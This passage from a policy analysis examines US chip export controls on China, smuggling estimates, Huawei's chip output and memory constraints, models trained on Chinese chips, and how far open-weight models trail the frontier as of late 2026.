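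By the definition given earlier, the United States is a holdout. This is not new, since 4E091 exempted published weights from the start. But the Diffusion Rule established that weights could be subject to export controls, and it gave the US government a legal claim over weights that others trained with American chips. Under that rule, a future government could have restricted releases abroad by removing one exemption, whereas now it would have to start again.

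### How many chips get past the rules

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips totaling 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is 3 percent of the world's total but about a third of China's. China had acquired roughly another 1.2 million H100e by buying chips legally or making them in its own factories. The 90 percent range for smuggled chips is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, or between a fifth and well over half of China's computing power.

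Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, about nine-tenths of it from two cases. In one, American prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or around 141,000 H100e. In the other, the press has reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia could find in its data centres. Most of these allegations have not been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI still considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, because journalists and investigators miss a lot.

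Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. The Malaysian trade records described earlier also suggest smuggling. The $3.2 billion gap between the two countries' figures would equal about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case, though some of these chips may also appear in the public allegations.

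Smuggling grew from about 160,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which the US has never licensed for sale to China. By these estimates, smuggling brought in more computing power in an average quarter of 2025 than licensed H200 sales did in Nvidia's best quarter. It is uncertain whether this continued into 2026, because the authorities have broken up several large operations.

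Smuggled chips are less useful for frontier training than the same number held by one developer would be, because they went to many buyers. The median estimate of their number is more than twice the 290,000 H100s that an Astra-sized run needs for 100 days, but vendors told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips, and one for 2,000. Large diversions are the exception. If one developer had received all the servers in the Supermicro case, it could have finished a run the size of Grok 4's in little more than three months.

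These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, a practice that was usually legal until November 2026. Restricting rentals may make smuggling more profitable, as earlier restrictions did. In the few months of 2025 when the United States blocked exports of the H20, smugglers sold over $1 billion worth of chips in China, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Epoch AI. Reselling the chips is not a crime there, so all enforcement has to happen before they cross the border.

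That enforcement has been hesitant. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, cites reports that the Commerce Department had delayed for months adding Megaspeed to its Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling controlled goods to a listed company without a licence. The department added Megaspeed and six other south-east Asian entities on 23 November 2026, after the delay had become public.

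### What stricter enforcement could achieve

Rhodium Group projects how two opposite American policies would change the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

Under the transactional policy, the United States lets Chinese companies rent its chips, but only through the big American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it blocks remote access and smuggling, and withdraws the H200 licences. Both policies depend on how fast China expands its own chip production.

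| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement therefore makes a much bigger difference if China's chip industry does badly than if it does well. It also works quickly, doubling the gap from 6 to 12 times by 2027. Even the transactional policy assumes that the United States stops smuggling and unregulated rental, because Chinese companies would otherwise have little reason to accept American terms.

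The gap under the transactional policy looks worse for the United States than it is, because some of the computing power counted as China's would belong to American companies, which could withdraw it at any time. A Chinese developer that relied on it would have access to the chips only as long as the US government approved of how it used them.

Rhodium Group expects neither policy and thinks the most likely result is a muddle, in which fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House keep the United States from committing to either. The record supports this. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington restricted the H20, allowed it again, licensed the much faster H200, and then cut off rented chips while formally leaving the H200 policy in place. Chip supply takes years to build up, so a control that lasts only six months may do little more than prompt China to stockpile.

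### Objections from China and from industry

Chinese officials reject the controls altogether. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures the day after the bureau released the November rule, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman promised that China would do what was necessary to protect its rights. China could retaliate through its rare earths and circuit boards. But Beijing has also kept out American chips itself, first the H20 and then, to some extent, the H200, to make Chinese companies buy Chinese chips.

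Nvidia has objected to the controls mainly on commercial and strategic grounds. Its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. Others who share this view say that controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and they would rather keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments makes the argument harder to test, because China now gets few legal chips and has no reason to stay dependent on them.

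Cloud and data-centre companies have narrower complaints, such as having to find out who ultimately owns each customer and which of their sites count as linked. Morrison Foerster also objects to the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers, which it calls contestable. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may now wonder whether it broke the law.

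Rhodium Group describes an opposing camp that includes the American developer Anthropic and wants the tightest possible controls. Its members expect AI systems to take over much of the work of building their successors, and believe that a lead in computing power will matter most during that period. They also argue that the United States can accept slowing its own developers for the sake of safety only if China slows down too. Parrack's work on the American lead, discussed earlier, examines the same trade-off.

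### Exclusion in degrees

China could still do a frontier training run even if the gap were as wide as Rhodium Group projects under strict enforcement. If world chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, buyers will have acquired about 125 million H100e by the end of 2027. With 72 percent of them, the United States would have 90 million, and China would have a twelfth as many, or 7.5 million. On the current trend, a frontier run in 2027 would be five times the size of Astra's and need about 1.45 million H100s for 100 days, or about a fifth of China's computing power.

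This is a rough calculation, and a shortage of memory chips could slow the growth it assumes. No single Chinese company is likely to control a fifth of the national total, so a run on that scale would probably require the state to pool chips from several companies. Chinese developers have also reported delays for lack of chips, which suggests that the controls hurt them. But premise 3 requires the controls to exclude a rival, and so far they have left China with fewer chips at higher prices, which is still enough for several frontier models.

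The premise holds much better for countries that have no chip industry and no established smuggling trade. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates need American licences for every large cluster, and since November 2026 so do Malaysia and Indonesia, unless the chips are for an American company. If the United States refused them, none of these four countries could build a frontier cluster from smuggled or local chips. France and Germany can still import chips for their own use without a licence, but only because the United States has chosen not to require one.

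## China's own AI chips as a way round the controls

Premise 4 is that a state shut out of the chip market cannot soon make enough comparable chips of its own. China is the only excluded state with an industry large enough to try. Several Chinese companies design AI chips, including Cambricon and Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, but Huawei leads by a wide margin. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Cambricon shipped about 142,000 chips that year, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). Huawei's output is therefore a fair but somewhat low estimate of China's total.

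### What limits production

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's processors. It has no EUV machines, so it uses repeated exposures on deep-ultraviolet ones. Each extra exposure takes time, costs money and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best process in mass production still fits only 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its roughly twofold lead through 2030, since SMIC's next process should raise density by only 20 percent.

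A Chinese EUV machine would remove this limit. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML delivered its first demonstration EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019. China should need less time because it already knows that the method works, but Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to make a difference until after 2030.

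SMIC can expand with foreign deep-ultraviolet machines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that one ASML model good enough for SMIC's 7-nanometre chips was still legal to sell to China. It adds that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American equipment controls months late or not at all, which gives Chinese factories time to stockpile the equipment.

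Large dies lower SMIC's yield (the share of dies that work) because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. A die is a single piece of silicon, and an AI chip may contain several. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 percent of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a Huawei phone chip work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies intact. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that SMIC's yields were below 50 percent when TSMC's were about 90 percent.

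Huawei has responded by shrinking its dies. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 joins two of about 400. With the defect density in Epoch AI's example, the yield formula given earlier gives a yield of 18 percent for the larger dies and 35 percent for the smaller ones. More of the small dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer supplies over three times as many good ones. The 950 performs two-thirds as much arithmetic as the 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides about twice the computing power. Making a slower chip was probably the best use of a poor manufacturing process, but it may also be a sign that SMIC is struggling, as McGuire suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

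Memory limits Huawei's chip production more than SMIC's wafer supply does. Patel and colleagues calculated that Ascend chips needed at most 20,000 wafers a month, while SMIC would have advanced capacity for 60,000 by the end of 2026. With unlimited memory, Huawei could have made over 5 million Ascend 910Cs that year.

It lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's main supplier is CXMT, which makes ordinary memory well but had hardly begun on HBM when the United States cut off foreign supplies at the end of 2024. CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so capacity added in the autumn yields no finished chips until the next year. Other Chinese chip designers want the same memory, and customers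 are paying to secure it. Cunningham mentions a $7 billion supply agreement between CXMT and ByteDance.

Until 2026, Huawei relied on stockpiles of foreign-made chip dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, which were ordered through intermediaries in breach of the export controls. Chinese companies had also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung, before those sales ended. The HBM stockpile let Huawei make hundreds of thousands of Ascend 910C chips with little Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

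The chips China does make are less useful because their software is less mature. Developers have refined their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is over a decade younger, and Blablová and Rahman report complaints of crashes, instability and poor documentation. Huawei has sent its own engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to get their training code running. The best utilisation it has reported for a large run, on about 6,000 Ascends, is around 30 percent. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw speed of an Ascend 950 but does eight to ten times as much useful work in frontier training.

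### Epoch AI's forecast

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip output from the memory available to the company. The median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The last column of the table below converts the chips to H100e using their rated speeds, and its rows add up to slightly less than Epoch AI's own total of 880,000 H100e.

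| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half the chips use no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference when a model reads a prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip fetches from memory. Huawei reserves its HBM for the 950DT, which can also generate answers quickly.

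Nvidia will probably ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output provides less than 4 percent as much computing power, or at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

Without the foreign stockpile, the outlook is poor for a few years. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or about 1 percent of Nvidia's output, which could approach 100 million. This estimate leaves out smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR. Another 750,000 such chips a year, at the 950PR's speed, would raise the figure only to about 1.4 percent. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to Huawei would raise it to 11 percent, but that would cost over $40 billion a year, and nobody has smuggled memory on anything like that scale.

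In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese factories would start 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30 percent of them to HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. That is only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's output in 2026.

### Memory supply and compute per chip

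The forecast splits the gap in output between Nvidia and Huawei into two factors that are multiplied together, how much usable HBM each company gets and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. The figures compare Nvidia with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, so the gap for 2026 is much wider than the 25-fold gap in total output.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
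| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

China is therefore likely to solve much of its memory problem by 2028 and still gain only a factor of two, because Nvidia's chips are improving so fast. Nvidia is moving to denser TSMC processes and putting more dies into each package, and it plans to stack dies from 2028. Huawei can also use larger packages, which must provide most of the fourfold gain it promises between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. It also plans to stack one processor die on another, a method it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend to use it is due in 2030. Stacking makes the yield problem worse. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example,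 half the pairs of phone dies would work, compared with about 1 percent of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies.

Huawei's chips compare better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, than on arithmetic speed. Chip designers have found it easier to add arithmetic than to move data faster, so a lead of several years gives a smaller advantage in bandwidth. The Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but slightly more bandwidth. Generating each new token requires reading the model's weights from memory again, so bandwidth often determines how fast a chip can serve users. Total bandwidth may therefore be the better measure for a state that wants to run many copies of a model. Training depends more on arithmetic, so the wider gap in compute matters more for producing weights.

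### Why forecasts differ

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that Huawei's output would fall from 805,000 chips to between 250,000 and 300,000 in 2026, unless more foreign memory reached China. Epoch AI's later estimate is five times as high. The two forecasts nearly agree on the supply of Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI thinks will be enough for 240,000 chips. They differ mainly because of the 950PR, which Huawei announced after the SemiAnalysis forecast, and a larger remaining stock of foreign memory. Patel and colleagues were roughly right about the shortage but underestimated how far Huawei could design around it.

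McGuire's December 2025 analysis starts from assumed numbers of chips and doesn't model memory. In the median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. In the high case, it makes twice as many, but its output still falls from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is midway between the two cases for 2026. The two analyses give similar percentages because in both, Nvidia improves its chips while increasing production.

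More positive forecasts tend to count chips and compare China with its own past. A column on the Chinese site Sina Finance (2026) cites an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS that Chinese companies shipped 1.7 million AI chips in 2025 and will ship over 10 million in 2030. That is a sixfold increase, or 43 percent a year, before counting any gain in speed. If the average Chinese chip of 2030 equals one or two H100s, which is reasonable given Huawei's plans for the 960 and 970, 10 million chips would provide 10 to 20 million H100e. UBS's forecast is therefore close to Epoch AI's optimistic case, in which China remains a distant second even though its chip industry grows rapidly.

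The period after 2030 is much harder to predict. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *serving llm on huawei cloudmatrix* argues that China could overtake the United States in computing power by then if it masters EUV lithography and American data centres run short of electricity. Both conditions are plausible, but neither would help China much before the end of the decade.

### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

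Until recently, Chinese developers trained hardly any large models on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips. In January 2024, iFlytek's Spark 3.5 became the first model whose developer reported training it entirely on Chinese chips.

The largest known example is LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan released in June 2026. *LongCat-2.0*, the page published with the weights, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. The standard formula puts its training compute at 1.0×10²⁵ FLOP, three times that of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Meituan says that the whole run took place on "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of closely linked specialised chips, and used millions of accelerator-days without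 having to return to an earlier saved version.

Sources disagree about the hardware. The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* cites a company statement for the figure of 50,000 Chinese chips. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says that the official material gives neither a number nor a make, and that outsiders guessed the chip was Huawei's 910C. Cunningham thinks the older Ascend 910B is more likely, because Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than the 80 gigabytes of an Nvidia H800, and a 910C has 128. But a 910C consists of two dies with 64 gigabytes each, so if Meituan's engineers counted each die as one accelerator, the 910C would also fit Meituan's description.

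Cunningham checked whether the story is possible and estimated that 50,000 chips of the 910B class, at 30 percent utilisation and with an allowance for breakdowns, would complete the run in about 33 days, or 1.7 million accelerator-days. That only just agrees with Meituan's "millions". By rated speed, 50,000 910Bs equal about 19,000 H100s.

The model is good but not at the frontier. By Meituan's and rival developers' measurements, it scores 59.5 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (58.6) and well below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (69.2). According to Cunningham, independent tests place it lower, near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models.

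China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, has been more open about its hardware. It trained Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters and 17 billion active, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, using Huawei's MindSpore software instead of the usual American tools. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) summarises the company's 32-page technical report, which describes the cluster in enough detail for others to follow. 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), citing a Huawei announcement, reports that China Telecom used Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD system for the training. China Telecom designed the model around the chips, which made training 15 to 30 percent faster, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026).

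Xing4.1-Preview came third for both coding and agent tasks in the November 2026 rankings by SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing group. On agent tasks it scored 96.2, only 0.4 points behind the leaders. The leaders were the "Flash" models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, which are smaller and cheaper than those companies' best models.

Its cluster of eight thousand chips was also small, equal to about 6,200 H100s. At 30 percent utilisation it could process a trillion tokens in 15 hours, so even 20 trillion would take less than two weeks. This is enough to show that Huawei's system works for a model of this size, but it is little evidence of how the system would perform with 100,000 chips, when breakdowns and delays between chips multiply.

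ByteDance had done something similar earlier without announcing it. In December 2026 Zhu Wenjia, a manager in its AI research team, disclosed that the company had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, 第一财经 reports. ByteDance had published the weights in August 2025. It did not say which chips it used or how many. The models have 36 billion parameters and were trained on 12 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek-V3. Zhu expects Chinese chips to support larger runs in future but admits that the company is still well behind the leading foreign laboratories, according to 东方财富网's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026).

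Zhipu says it trained GLM-Image, a picture generator with 16 billion parameters released in January 2026, entirely on Ascend chips. Some journalists reported the same of GLM-5, the much larger language model that followed in February, but Zhipu mentioned Chinese chips only for running it. Alibaba has begun to train its next Qwen model on chips from T-Head, which will be a harder test because Qwen models rank near the top in China.

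DeepSeek provides the main evidence on the other side. In 2025 it tried to train a model known as R2 on Ascends, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also blame Huawei's chips for delaying DeepSeek's next model, V4. DeepSeek had adapted V4 to run on Ascends by its release in April 2026, and Reuters reported that the company had used some for training, though that may have meant only post-training. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham finds that enough to serve V4's users and do much of its post-training, but sees no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

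Post-training at that scale now clearly works. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a system that links 384 Ascend chips. Passing tokens between the model's experts took 7.6 percent of the time, though many engineers had feared it would overwhelm such a system.

Developers have therefore completed pre-training runs of up to about 10²⁵ FLOP on Chinese chips. That is a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated total, but nearer to what China's best open-weight developers use. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, took about 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP if Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as LongCat. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could repeat that run in about 49 days, or up to 146 if things went badly. Experiments and smaller trial models may take four times as much compute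 as the final run, so Cunningham estimates that a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. Huawei should make 320,000 950DTs in 2026.

### What Horinger could train

Huawei's largest known data centre is at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, and uses the company's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks its construction with satellite images and uses the cooling towers' fans and steam to judge which buildings are operating. Three were running by August 2026, with computing power equivalent to an estimated 81,000 H100s and an estimated 170 megawatts of power for the equipment. According to Epoch AI, that is 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest American site.

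Epoch AI rates the site at 1.6×10²⁰ operations per second for 8-bit numbers. The 910C has no built-in mode for 8-bit training, so the usual 16-bit speed of half as much, 8×10¹⁹, is the better figure. At 40 percent utilisation, the time for 10²⁶ FLOP is

10²⁶ ÷ (8×10¹⁹ × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days.

The table repeats this for larger runs and for less favourable assumptions. The last column is for training that makes progress only 60 percent of the time because of failures and restarts, a figure within the range Cunningham considers realistic.

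| Training run | 40% utilisation | 30% utilisation | 30% utilisation, with stoppages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 36 days | 48 days | 80 days |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 6 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| almost 10²⁷ FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 12 months | 16 months | 26 months |

A site built entirely with Huawei's chips could pass the former American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within three months, even on the least favourable assumptions. Nobody has reported a training run of that size on Ascend chips. Such a run would use ten times as much compute as LongCat, and the chips are in separate buildings, so the links between them may be too slow for the chips to work as one machine. Huawei also has customers to supply with these chips.

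The site's estimated cost of $6.4 billion comes to about $79,000 per H100e, compared with $50,000 at the Anthropic-Amazon site in Indiana. That difference is a serious burden for a commercial developer, but a government that regarded frontier weights as a matter of national security could easily pay it.

### One run and the next

A country needs a stock of chips to do one frontier training run, and it needs that stock to grow as fast as the largest runs do if it is to stay near the frontier. China's position is very different for these two requirements.

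Huawei's output in 2026, excluding the 950PRs, which it designed for inference, comes to about 490,000 H100e. Chips from 2025 add about 550,000. An Astra-sized run would need 390,000 H100e for 100 days at 30 percent utilisation, so China could attempt one on domestically assembled chips. However, many of those chips contain TSMC dies and Korean memory, and the government would have to take them from dozens of companies.

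The next table shows how many H100e are needed to finish, in 100 days at 30 percent utilisation, a run one-tenth the size of the world's largest, and how quickly that number rises. The largest run might keep growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, or slow to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which sales of computing power are growing.

| Year | Needed if the largest run grows fivefold a year | Needed if it grows 2.5-fold a year | Huawei's output that year |
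|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 39,000 | 39,000 | 880,000 |
| 2028 | 960,000 | 240,000 | about 1 million, on Chinese HBM alone |
| 2030 | 24 million | 1.5 million | 12–18 million, in the optimistic case |

If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, Huawei's entire 2028 output would barely be enough for a run a tenth of the frontier's size, and by 2030 even the optimistic estimate of its output would be too small. If they grow 2.5-fold a year, Huawei could easily supply a run of that size throughout the period. A full-size frontier run in 2030 would then need 15 million H100e, about as many as Huawei could make that year in the optimistic case. This slower growth is more likely by 2030, because fivefold growth cannot outpace the supply of chips indefinitely.

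Epoch AI expects a fourth large building to open at Horinger in December 2026, and a fifth, with Ascend 950s, to bring the site to 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. If the largest training run has grown to 10²⁸ FLOP by then, as the fivefold trend implies, the expanded site would need more than seven years to complete a run of that size.

Premise 4 looks sound until about 2028 and doubtful from 2030 if the test is whether China can make comparable chips in sufficient numbers to rival the American leaders. It is much weaker if the test is whether China can reach a fixed level of capability. Developers have already used Chinese chips to produce published weights that would have been close to the frontier two years earlier, and nothing in the forecasts would stop Chinese developers from doing the same with larger models. They are still held back by a shortage of compute. The founder of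 MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, told an audience in December 2026 that lack of compute had been the greatest constraint on its M4 model, and he gave the result 50 points out of 100, iNews24 reports.

### Whether the controls speed self-reliance

Critics of the controls object that they created the industry they were supposed to prevent. They argue that companies unable to buy Nvidia's chips will struggle with Huawei's CANN software until it works, which they would have no reason to do if they could buy from Nvidia. Cao (2026), in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*, describes Chinese chipmakers trying to build a complete domestic ecosystem under this pressure.

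The usual reply is that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. China set up its national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips. Blablová and Rahman point out that its 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weakness. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also dates the effort to well before the current boom. Patel and colleagues argue that China's leaders want to control every layer of the technology, whatever the United States is willing to sell. Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia's H20 while Washington allowed it support this view, although McGuire considers them a negotiating tactic to get better chips.

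The reply is right about the government but leaves out how the controls affected companies. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips, despite the government's plans. By May 2025, its chief executive said the share had fallen to 50 percent. Huawei gained customers who push its chips to their limits and report what fails. Nvidia's software became good through the same kind of feedback. In November 2026, DeepSeek published code that runs one step of its models on Huawei's Ascend 950 at 98.5 percent of the chip's peak speed. Orders are also growing. That month, China Mobile opened bidding for 52,160 AI chips, two and a half times as many as in its previous round.

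Controls on equipment and memory work differently, because they create no customers for Huawei and directly limit what it can make. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were plentiful, while Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips of all kinds. The gap gives a rough idea of the controls' effect. In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. Memory controls also encourage CXMT to invest, but learning to stack memory takes years even with generous funding.

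The objection is therefore strongest against a ban on finished chips and weakest against limits on the means of making them. But lifting the ban would immediately give Chinese developers more compute. McGuire calculates that if Nvidia had sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, they would have provided more computing power than China could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. The ban delays Chinese developers now but helps Huawei to replace Nvidia later, whereas sales may keep them dependent on Nvidia for longer. A government that needs a weight restriction to last only two or three years has good reason to keep the ban. If it needs the restriction to last into the 2030s, it cannot count on chip scarcity under either policy.

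## Producing near-frontier weights with less computing power

Premise 5 is that a state short of chips cannot use better methods or distillation to produce frontier weights with much less compute. The leading Chinese developers have about a tenth as much compute as the leading American ones, yet their best published weights are only months behind the best American models. Either compute matters less than the premise implies, or something makes up for the lack of it.

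### How far behind the best open weights are

Analysts usually estimate the lag by taking the best open-weight model on some date, finding the first closed model that scored as well, and counting the days between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model on sale, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

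Lags measured at release make open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka also gives lags at release for older models, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day in a period. On its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, the best open models were four months behind from January to late May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. Epoch uses a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of repeated calculations on resampled test scores. If the open model must score higher outright, the average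 lag is six months.

Another approach compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to such data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. The length of the tasks closed models could complete was doubling every 5.5 months, so at any given time they could complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models could.

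The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for such work, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a seven-month lag in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measured a somewhat shorter lag in cybersecurity. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

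### What the choice of tests does to the figure

The same model can have very different lags on different tests. The table compares AISI's results for two Chinese models with those in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal website that uses Artificial Analysis's general index.

| Open-weight model | General index | Short hacking tasks | Long simulated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
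| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 4 months | Nearly 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.2 months | 5 months | More than 7 months |

The simulated attack has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Open models seem to fall further behind on tasks that require sustained planning. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results from short tasks because it has only a few such simulations.

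Trends in the lag also depend on the test. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a straight line through the recent lags on Artificial Analysis's main index, which put the lag at zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this forecast because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka's figure for 3 December, on a related index from the same company, was 93 days.

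A fixed set of tests makes the gap between open and closed models appear to shrink. Once every good model scores near the maximum, their scores no longer reveal differences between them, even if the best closed models can do things the tests don't cover. SemiAnalysis therefore uses different tests for different periods. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as permanently catching up, since the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible.

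Epoch AI names two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so a comparison with models on sale leaves those out. If a company uses a model privately for three months before selling it, an open model that appears to be four months behind is really seven months behind.

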